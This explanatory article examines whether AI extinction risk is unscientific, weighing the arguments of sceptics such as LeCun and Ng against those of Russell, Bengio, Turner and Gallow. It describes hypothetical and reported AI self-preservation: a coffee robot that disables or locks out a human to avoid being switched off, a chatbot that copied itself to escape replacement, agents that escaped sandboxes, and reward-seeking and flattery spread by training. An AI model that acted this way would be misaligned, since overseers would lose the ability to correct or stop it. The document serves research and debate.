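# Prominent machine learning researchers' arguments that AI extinction risk is unscientific

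## Who called extinction fears unscientific, and what they meant

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. "Existential risk" is broader, because it also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects. Some of the best-known researchers in machine learning, in which programs learn from data, take extinction risk seriously, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Others of comparable standing, above all Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, have dismissed it in statements to journalists and the US Senate. They often present their objections as scientific, saying that the fear belongs to science fiction, lacks evidence, concerns machines that nobody has invented, or cannot be tested. These are different objections, and answering one may not answer the others.

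### The worry and its vocabulary

Karina Vold, a philosopher of AI at the University of Toronto, reduced the worry to three premises: humans may build a machine that outsmarts every other intelligence, they may be unable to control it, and it may do things they do not want, including killing everyone. Will Heaven summarised these premises in an MIT Technology Review article, which Low (2023) reposted as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. Each premise is only a claim that something is possible, and Ng's complaint about testing is aimed at arguments of this form. Other versions of the worry do not depend on a machine disobeying. Bengio, for instance, also fears that people would give a very capable system malicious or careless instructions.

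Both camps use a few technical terms. An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train a system to increase or reduce. Designers first train the model underneath a chatbot, for example, to reduce its error in predicting the next word of a text. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and takes many steps toward a goal. It might find a bug in a program, fix it and test the fix. *Alignment* is the match between what a system pursues and what its designers or users intend, and *misalignment* is the lack of that match.

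Ng gave a good example of misalignment, though he didn't call it that, in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). For years YouTube tuned its recommendation engine to maximise user engagement, and even its employees were not broadly aware that this led the algorithm to amplify hateful content. The engine met its objective, but that objective was a poor proxy for what people wanted. Researchers who worry about extinction expect such gaps to become dangerous in far more capable agents. Bengio told Rudyard Griffiths in a June 2023 interview for the Canadian outlet The Hub that "it's very hard to ask the machine to do what we intend".

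### The sceptics

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind current AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. When he first set out his case, he was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook, later Meta. He now has his own company, AMI Labs, which according to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, is a Paris firm building world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave.

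Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that LeCun told a press event in Paris there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He denies that this would put humanity in danger. He holds that intelligent machines will have no wish to dominate anyone and that engineers will make them safe as they build them.

Ng co-founded Google's AI lab, Google Brain, in 2011, helped start the online teaching company Coursera and was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. He also worked with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman before they ran Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose warnings he now rejects. His position has shifted more than LeCun's. In 2015 he laughed off the question. In June 2023, he replied to a public warning that Hinton and Bengio had signed. He wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't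 Get It!* (Ng, 2023) that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction but felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and promised to consult people with opposing views. By December he had spoken with many of the leading people who disagreed with him and told the Senate that he still did not get it. He accepts that AI carries other risks, including bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentration of power.

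Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, wrote an essay with LeCun that framed one of the main arguments. He reasoned from biology that animals have survival instincts because they evolved them, and that AI systems have no such history. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who works on AI and cognitive science, joined LeCun in a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 on whether AI research poses an existential threat. They argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Mitchell told Griffiths beforehand that present systems have no desires or agency of their own. The only scenario she found plausible was misuse by bad actors, and she expected the many layers of modern society to absorb even that shock. She said she could not possibly answer a question about AI 500 years from now.

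Two other prominent researchers have made related complaints. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, who did foundational work on neural machine translation, told VentureBeat in 2023 that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He thought senators had neglected the harms and benefits of existing systems. But he also said that a rogue AI could of course be dangerous, and that a letter absolutely ruling one out would be ridiculous. His objection is mostly about where attention goes. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works at the French institute Inria, is harsher. In an interview for the newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he called superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "a science-fiction term", and said of the reasoning that leads Hinton to expect it that "none of the steps in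 this argument is credible".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI hype, sometimes appears on lists of sceptics, and he shares some of their premises. He has written that superintelligent machines will not arrive soon and, in line with LeCun's view, that greater intelligence does not automatically lead to world domination. But he reaches a different conclusion and remains uneasy. Nelson, in *Maybe it is time to fear the robots*, quotes him saying that "we have absolutely no way, so far, of predicting or regulating what comes next".

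### From an essay to a mass topic

Ng made the best-known early dismissal in 2015, at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Zador and LeCun (2019) made a fuller argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published on Scientific American's blog network on 26 September 2019. They wrote that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because intelligence and social dominance went together in human evolution.

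On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the same day, counted more than 350 signatories besides Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Heaven that the drafters chose "extinction" because "existential risk" can mean many things to many people. The more precise word also gave sceptics a much more definite claim to attack. Within weeks Ng had written his letter, LeCun had called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", and the Toronto debate had taken place.

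The US Senate heard from both sides on 6 December 2023. *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) introduced the session as a forum on AI's long-term risks and on "preventing doomsday scenarios". Bengio began his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) with the speed of progress, noting that in 2019 the most advanced language model could not reliably count to ten. Ng called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" and roughly estimated the chance of extinction by AI takeover within a century at one in ten million.

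The dispute returned in 2026 with a far larger audience. In May, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported that LeCun called extinction fears "extremely destructive", partly because of their effect on teenagers. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, Ng, Hinton and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li shared a stage in Las Vegas. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Hinton called recent developments "scary" there and pointed to AI systems that had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test them.

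On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that their employees earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the post became much more explosive when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed it. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The worry and the numbers were not new, as Hinton had long since put the chance at 10% to 20%. But millions of people now learned for the first time that researchers inside the companies talked this way.

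Politicians responded within days. President Trump said he had no such concerns, while company staff, US lawmakers and the European Union called for limits (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Coxon's post had 110 million views when Axios wrote about it, and 150 million by 17 September. That day, Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He added that the industry was stoking them for its own ends. On 1 October, LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and blamed the summer's incidents on careless engineering.

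### Four complaints under one name

"Unscientific" has a fairly exact meaning in the philosophy of science. Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a claim belongs to empirical science only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it, but no search could rule out "Somewhere there is a purple swan." Popper placed unfalsifiable claims outside empirical science without calling them false or meaningless. Whether a claim about extinction is falsifiable depends on its wording. "AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030" would be refuted if people were alive in 2031, but no period of survival would refute "AI could kill everyone some day." Probability estimates are also hard to falsify. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will not contradict someone who gave extinction by then a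 15% chance, because that estimate also made survival the likelier outcome.

Most of the sceptics' statements are not about falsifiability. It helps to sort them by what observation would settle the matter for the speaker.

Zador and LeCun say that the fear is false. They ask, "Why would a sentient AI want to take over the world?" and answer, "It wouldn't." This is a claim about how minds and machines work, and evidence could undermine it, for example if a system sought power or resisted being switched off although nobody had trained or told it to. So they treat the extinction claim as an ordinary scientific claim that is mistaken.

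Someone who calls the fear **unsupported** makes a weaker claim, that the danger may be real but nobody has given a good reason to believe in it. Ng told the Senate, "I don't see any plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction." Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging company Signal and a critic of the AI industry rather than a machine learning researcher, said more bluntly in Heaven's article that there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950". A detailed and believable path to extinction would answer the complaint. Capabilities or behaviours in existing systems that would make a later loss of control more likely would partly answer it. Because such evidence can emerge over time, the complaint could have been fair in 2023 and no longer fair by 2026.

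Ng's Mars remark was an argument that the worry is **premature**. LeCun made the same argument when he asked Griffiths about human-level AI: "how can we make it safe if we haven't invented it yet?" He compared the demand to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. The arrival of the technology, or at least of a design for it, would settle this objection. Ng's comparison also implies that the danger could become real, since overcrowding on Mars would be a real problem for anyone who lived there. Bengio disputes the timing but not the comparison. He told Griffiths that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years off, because preparing for it will take a long time.

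Only the charge that the claim is **untestable** concerns falsifiability, and it leaves open whether the claim is true. Ng told the Senate that most arguments for extinction risk amount to "it could happen", and that "trying to prove that it can't is akin to proving a negative". He wrote that he could not prove AI harmless, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth will not lead hostile aliens here. Some of the worried researchers' allies agree that the claim is untestable. Vold signed the extinction statement, but she had written that speculation about how or when such events might occur is "subjective and not empirically verifiable". Cho said these forecasts "are not like the hard sciences", and that this was perfectly fine.

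Ng has made at least three of these complaints. In his Senate statement, the remark about proving a negative comes a page or so before his own numerical estimate, which looks inconsistent, since he could not estimate a risk that was beyond all reasoning. He is probably objecting to arguments that stop at "it could happen". He asked the government to fund agencies that would list the steps to each catastrophe and estimate the probability of every step. His 2026 phrase, "much more science fiction than science", is harder to place because it would fit any of the four complaints. So would the statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that such predictions are not based on science, as CBS News (2026) paraphrased him.

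In June 2023, Griffiths asked LeCun what he would have to see to become as concerned as Hinton. LeCun named no observation. He said that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" about the pace of progress, and repeated that he did not believe an intelligent system must want to dominate. That places him with those who call the fear false, but leaves unclear what would show that he was wrong. Ng told the Senate that there might be an early warning before terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, because drug companies would first start to produce large numbers of new cures quickly and cheaply. He suggested no equivalent signal for an AI takeover.

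## The argument that intelligence brings no drive to dominate

In their essay for Scientific American, Zador and LeCun tried to show that the fear of an AI takeover rests on a mistake about what intelligence is. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It provides the means to the goal and never the goal itself.
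2. Humans associate intelligence with dominance because of their own history. Among violent primates, intelligence was key to social dominance and reproductive success, and natural selection hardwired the instincts to survive and reproduce.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. AI systems therefore have no drive to survive or to dominate, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

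Both sides accept the first premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on AI catastrophe, calls his version the orthogonality thesis. As J. Dmitri Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom thinks that an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent and still want only to make paperclips. Zador and LeCun infer that people are free to choose a machine's goals, while Bostrom infers that nobody should expect those goals to resemble human ones unless someone has taken great care over them.

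The premises show only that AI lacks one source of a drive to dominate, natural selection. To conclude that AI has no such drive, Zador and LeCun would also have to show that there are no other sources. Their critics have proposed two. An agent might seek survival and power because they help with some quite different goal, or the process of training and selling AI systems might select for such behaviour.

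### Elephants, orangutans and the smartest people

Zador and LeCun support the second premise with elephants and orangutans, two of the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. Females do not seek dominance, and males only occasionally fight over females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

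The animals do show that a clever creature need not want high rank. But rank is a relation within a species, while extinction risk concerns what one kind of creature does to another, and there the comparison with animals is much less comforting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich write that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and they attribute this to human intelligence. They also cite what Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem, that the fate of gorillas now depends entirely on humans, their cleverer relatives. Orangutans are in the same position. People clear their forests for palm oil because they want the land, not because they have an urge to dominate orangutans.

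Animal behavior also can't settle the question of self-preservation. Elephants and orangutans both avoid danger, and Zador and LeCun themselves write that even the simplest organisms have survival instincts. Since every animal evolved, none can show how an intelligent agent without evolved instincts would behave.

The remark about clever people is even weaker. Zador and LeCun cite no study to support it, and people differ in temperament and opportunity as well as in intelligence. The remark is also about people who like power for its own sake, whereas the main objection to the essay is about agents that would seek power as a means to other goals.

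### The coffee robot

When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook in September 2019, a long argument broke out in the comments. A reader later published the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter called Elliot Olds opened with a point the essay had left out. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with making money. Survival here is an *instrumental goal*, one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, including self-preservation and power.

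Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, then gave the thesis a mathematical form. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some probability, "however small", that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot will necessarily press the button as part of the optimal solution, even without hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

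The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over time. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of where each action leads, and the rewards. Russell gave no figures, but three quantities are enough to check his claim. Let a delivered coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. Let *g*, the discount factor, be the value of a coffee that arrives one step late, so *g* = 0.99 means a loss of 1% for each step of delay. Let *c* be any penalty the designers attach to disabling the human, measured in coffees.

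A robot that fetches the coffee at once succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so this plan is worth 1 − *p*. A robot that first spends a step disabling the human is then sure to succeed, but it delivers one step late and pays the penalty, so its plan is worth *g* − *c*. Disabling the human is the better plan when *g* − *c* is greater than 1 − *p*, or in other words when

*p* > (1 − *g*) + *c*.

The right-hand side is the price of pressing the button, made up of the cost of the delay and the penalty.

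| Discount factor *g* | Penalty *c* | Disabling the human is the better plan when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | *p* is above 0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | *p* is above 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | *p* is above 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 1 | never |

Russell's "however small" holds exactly only in the first row, where delay doesn't reduce the reward and there is no penalty. With a discount of 1% per step, a robot with a 1-in-200 chance of being switched off by a human does better to go straight for the coffee, which is worth 0.995, than to press the button first, which is worth 0.99. The discount matters little if the steps are short. A robot that acts once a second and discounts by 1% an hour loses about three millionths of the coffee's value by stopping to press the button.

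The penalty matters much more. If it equals the value of a coffee, the robot never disables the human. But the penalty applies only to that action, and other actions may have the same effect. Suppose the robot can also keep the human away from the switch by locking the kitchen door, which takes one step and carries no penalty. If the human has a 5% chance of switching the robot off, fetching at once is worth 0.95, disabling the human is worth −0.01 and locking the door is worth 0.99. The robot therefore locks the door, and the human is unharmed but can no longer stop it. To prevent this behaviour, the designers would have to penalise every action that keeps the human from the switch, including those they have not thought of.

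None of this depends on the robot having any instinct, so the absence of evolved instincts is not enough for Zador and LeCun to conclude that a machine will not protect itself. Most of the thread was about the separate question of whether real machines resemble the robot.

### Rare solutions and weak drives

LeCun already knew the argument. He replied that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people could design superintelligent machines but were foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. He also said that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation ends and you can turn it off.

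That is true of a robot with one cup to fetch, but a robot with a longer job loses more if it is shut down early. Suppose the robot can deliver a coffee at every step, for ever, and that each time there is a probability *q* that the human switches it off for good before it delivers. With no penalty, disabling the human at the start is the better plan when *q* is greater than (1 − *g*)² / (1 − *g* + *g*²). For *g* = 0.99 this threshold is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for the single cup. If *q* is 1%, a robot that leaves the human alone can expect a discounted total of about 50 coffees, and one that disables the human about 99. The designers would then need a penalty of more than 49 coffees to deter it.

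LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, citing non-social animals such as orangutans, which do not try to dominate. He is right that an instrumental goal has no force of its own. In the single-cup model, pressing the button can never be worth more than the coffee it protects, and it is worth nothing once the coffee has arrived. But a weak drive still determines what an agent does if nothing stronger opposes it, and Russell's robot has no goal besides fetching coffee. The orangutan example is also weak evidence, because an animal that lives alone in a forest has little to gain from ruling others and would not try to even if its instrumental drives were strong.

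Zador objected to the word "optimal". He wrote that a robot that is not all-powerful takes a considerable risk by killing people, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. An all-powerful robot, he argued, has endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely answer. Russell replied that the behaviour was optimal in the model he had defined, and that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

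Both have a point. In the coffee model, the risk of retaliation has the same effect as a larger *c*, and the force field corresponds to the locked door. Zador therefore gives a good reason to think that killing people would seldom be a machine's best plan, but hardly any reason to think that it would let people switch it off. The difference matters for extinction risk because getting from a machine that people cannot stop to the death of everyone takes further steps, which the coffee model does not include.

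Bengio, who tried to mediate, thought part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing misalignment, but that Russell was not, because the remaining 0.1% was existential. Zador agreed with much of Bengio's summary, including that alignment was important and unsolved, but still thought killer robots were a distraction from more serious problems.

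LeCun also complained that the discussion was premature. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". He noted that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained each one in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task with no regard to that objective. Russell answered that we can see that systems better at achieving fixed objectives would be a problem without knowing how they will become better. Companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks in many steps, so the complaint about autonomy is now much weaker. LeCun's remark about training has held up better, and one of the main theorists of power-seeking came to a similar view.

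### How many goals make power useful?

Zador's claim that such solutions are rare can be made precise by asking for what share of possible goals an agent does best by avoiding shutdown and keeping its options open. Less than three months after the Facebook thread, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version of a theorem about this.

In a simple example, a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it is switched off. If it goes right, it can choose to spend the rest of its time in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. Each of these four end states has a different reward, and the robot maximises its average reward over the long run. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. The off state has the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the other three places does in the remaining 18. The robot therefore does best by avoiding shutdown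 for three quarters of these reward functions, whatever the rewards are for.

The general theorem applies to any environment with a similar symmetry. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could collect from there across many possible reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the result. If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state tends to have more power, however much the agent discounts the future. Here "tends to" means that if we start with any assignment of probabilities to reward functions and swap which states get which rewards in every possible way, more of the resulting versions will favour the state with more options than will favour the other. A second result is that if one action leads to a region containing a copy of the region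 another action leads to, the first action tends to be optimal. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single future, so the alternative tends to be optimal in such comparisons.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner stresses that power-seeking tendencies come from symmetries in the environment, and that the worry about them does not depend on projecting human ambition onto machines. This counts against Zador's argument, because in environments with these symmetries, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals.

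But "most" gives equal weight to every way of swapping the rewards, and designers do not choose reward functions at random. Someone who wants the robot to switch itself off at the fork can give that choice the highest reward. The theorem also describes optimal agents, which always find the best plan, and trained neural networks are not optimal agents. "Power" here means only having many options, and a robot that prefers a choice of three rooms to an off switch is very different from one that attacks people.

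Turner's thesis has a chapter that extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour, but he later came to have reservations. He decided that it was a misconception to treat a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal, as he had done in some of his earlier writing. In his later view, reward in training works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the network, and the trained network need not pursue reward at all. If so, a proof about what is best under most reward functions is not enough to predict what trained systems will do.

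Gallow tested the thesis of instrumental convergence differently, using decision theory, and most of it failed. He separated the claim that power, technology and resources would be useful to an agent from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. We can predict how the agent is likely to behave only from the second claim, which does not follow from the first. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the wealth. Likewise, safety from the switch is useful to the coffee robot whenever *p* is above zero, but it is worth pursuing only when *p* exceeds what the robot would give up to get it.

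Some people reply that gaining resources and improving itself would have little downside for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so people who make this reply are assuming they know the agent's desires, which we should not do under the orthogonality thesis. He gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind first, because doing so would delay the milk.

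To get a general result, Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices those desires would tend to make rational. He found that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He found no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. The third bias resembles Turner's result, but Gallow insists that having more choices later is not the same as having power in any ordinary sense. The biases can also conflict. Gallow explains in a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, that there are more possible plans that begin by opening up options, which favours them, but those plans are also less predictable, which counts against them. He admits that he does not know which effect will be stronger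 in a given decision.

Other philosophers doubt further parts of the thesis. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow had confirmed. Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is for an action to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts support the frightening conclusion.

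Gallow concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Zador and LeCun say the fear is false, whereas Gallow says that one well-known argument for it is weaker than claimed, and he calls for "more careful empirical work". He also grants Bostrom two assumptions he thinks are open to question, that Sia has desires at all and that they are effectively random. A system trained for a particular task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. What training does to a system's goals is an empirical question, and it bears on Zador and LeCun's third premise.

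### Training as a kind of breeding

Developers try out many versions of an AI system, keep the ones that do well and build the next generation from them. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this is enough for natural selection, even though AI systems did not evolve in the wild. He relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: the members of a population differ, some survive and reproduce better than others, and they pass on the features that helped. AI development meets all three. Since natural selection usually favours selfish creatures, Hendrycks expected competition between companies and countries to produce deceptive and power-seeking AI.

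Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but reject the conclusion. They point out that dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from having puppies. Blind selection favors selfishness, but when someone with foresight controls reproduction, the outcome depends on what that person wants. People still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich regard current AI as domesticated. They caution that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, because an army could breed it for killing, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

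They argue that market competition need not make AI unsafe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become steadily safer because passengers and regulators demand safety and accidents can ruin a company. Nuclear power became safer in a similar way. But they acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its makers don't understand its inner workings. Early plant breeders didn't understand genetics either, and some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

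Boudry and Friederich also consider a system that already has selfish aims and hides them from the people selecting it. They object that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. In a Darwinian version, selfishness would have to build up over many generations of systems without the designers noticing and selecting against it. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, selfish ones could well prevail, and that this would be very dangerous.

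The comparison with breeding has a weakness that Darwin noticed. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, quote his warning that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly change others unintentionally. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a language model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. They proved that the average level of any trait in the outputs then changes according to a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. When each output keeps the same trait score throughout, the formula is simply

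change in the trait = covariance(*w*, *s*),

where *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait and *w* is its probability after the training step divided by its probability before. A positive covariance means that outputs with the trait gained probability on average.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 answers flatter the user, and that 30 of those 40 and 20 of the other 60 are correct. The grader looks only at correctness, and one step of training makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely. The share of flattering answers then rises from 40 in 100 to 44 in 100 (30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.8), although the grader did not reward flattery.

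Soubki and colleagues found the same effect in a real but very small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, some of which came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. In runs where they were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The Price equation closely tracked the change throughout. In a simpler simulation, a trait that was not part of the reward spread when it was positively correlated with good answers and declined when the correlation was negative.

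This undermines the third premise more than Hendrycks' argument does, because it needs no competition between companies and no blind selection. An attentive breeder who judges only results can still breed in a trait they didn't intend. But selection can only increase a trait that is already there, so for self-preservation to spread, a model would have to show some of it during training, and the attempts in which it did would have to score better than average. Following hints is a far milder trait, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether self-preservation meets these conditions.

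On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published the Apollo Research paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test arguments about which traits training favours, which have so far been mostly qualitative. One trait of particular interest is reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever gets a high score instead of the task itself. Such a model would have a goal that nobody meant to give it, contrary to Zador and LeCun's conclusion that intelligence will serve whatever goals we set.

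The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking might prevail when training tasks are varied enough, even if it was very rare at the start. If the tasks are all alike, habits that suit them can earn high rewards without any reasoning about the reward. As the tasks become more varied, working out what the grader rewards becomes more useful.

So far the evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI reported that later training versions of an OpenAI model sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. The researchers used made-up documents to teach each version that the grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as the users, wanted something else. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong contributor vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose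 developers have released versions from before and after this kind of training. The two models differ in many ways, so the effect may depend on how developers train them.

### Survival goal or obedience to a prompt?

Hinton thinks that models have already shown a will to survive. In a lecture in London in July 2025, he described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers were about to replace it, and said that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compared such stories with the records of the experiments. In Apollo Research's version, the experimenters had told the model that it must pursue a goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They had also supplied an email that explained why the company was replacing it and how it might copy itself. The article treats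 the episode as improvised theatre in which the model played the part it had been given.

Hinton restated Russell's argument in his reply, telling the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals we gave it. Melanie Mitchell answered that people don't behave this way, and that someone you ask for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them. She thinks we see a survival instinct in chatbots because they use language so well, and notes that nobody suspects a video generator of trying to stay switched on.

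The prompts weaken Hinton's story more than his argument. Russell's robot also gets its goal from someone else, and the argument is that self-preservation can follow from such a goal. Telling a model that nothing else matters amounts to setting *c* to zero in the coffee model, where self-preservation should be most likely. In Mitchell's example, by contrast, *c* is very large, because people who fetch coffee also care about their friends, their reputation and staying out of prison. The prompts do undermine Hinton's stronger claim that the models "want to survive like we do". A better test would leave out the instruction to pursue a goal at all costs and see whether the behaviour remained, so the conduct of deployed agents under ordinary instructions is more informative than a scripted scene.

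The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo rejects the idea of survival as a subgoal. He holds that a system can care about existing only if it has something like a living body, with interdependent parts that would fall apart if the body stopped maintaining itself. On this view, a language model has no stake in what it writes, because its words do not affect whether it continues to exist. Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but the coffee robot presses its button without caring in his sense. Mitchell, who also thinks the survival instinct is an illusion, told Quanta Magazine that AI systems let loose with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

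## The argument that designers choose the objectives

In the same Facebook thread, the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun's main answer to the coffee robot was that no competent engineer would build it. He argued that people will choose the objective, put safeguards in it and fix it if it turns out to be wrong, though he did not deny that a machine with a bad objective could be dangerous. Like the argument about instincts, this is an argument that the fear is false. But it depends on engineering, so it would fail if designers could not write down the objective they want, or if the finished machine pursued something else.

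### Brakes, laws and Facebook

LeCun wrote that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but irrelevant because carmakers fit brakes. He thought a designer would also have to be rather incompetent to leave out a mechanism for adding terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. He expected machines to be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. He wrote that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such", and he saw no high risk of building one by accident.

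LeCun thinks humanity has been shaping the goals of others for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave. Laws can't remove someone's wish for money, but the threat of punishment gives that person an instrumental goal of not stealing. Societies control corporations and governments, which LeCun counts as superintelligent entities, in the same way. Engineers would not need to threaten a machine, since they could change its objectives.

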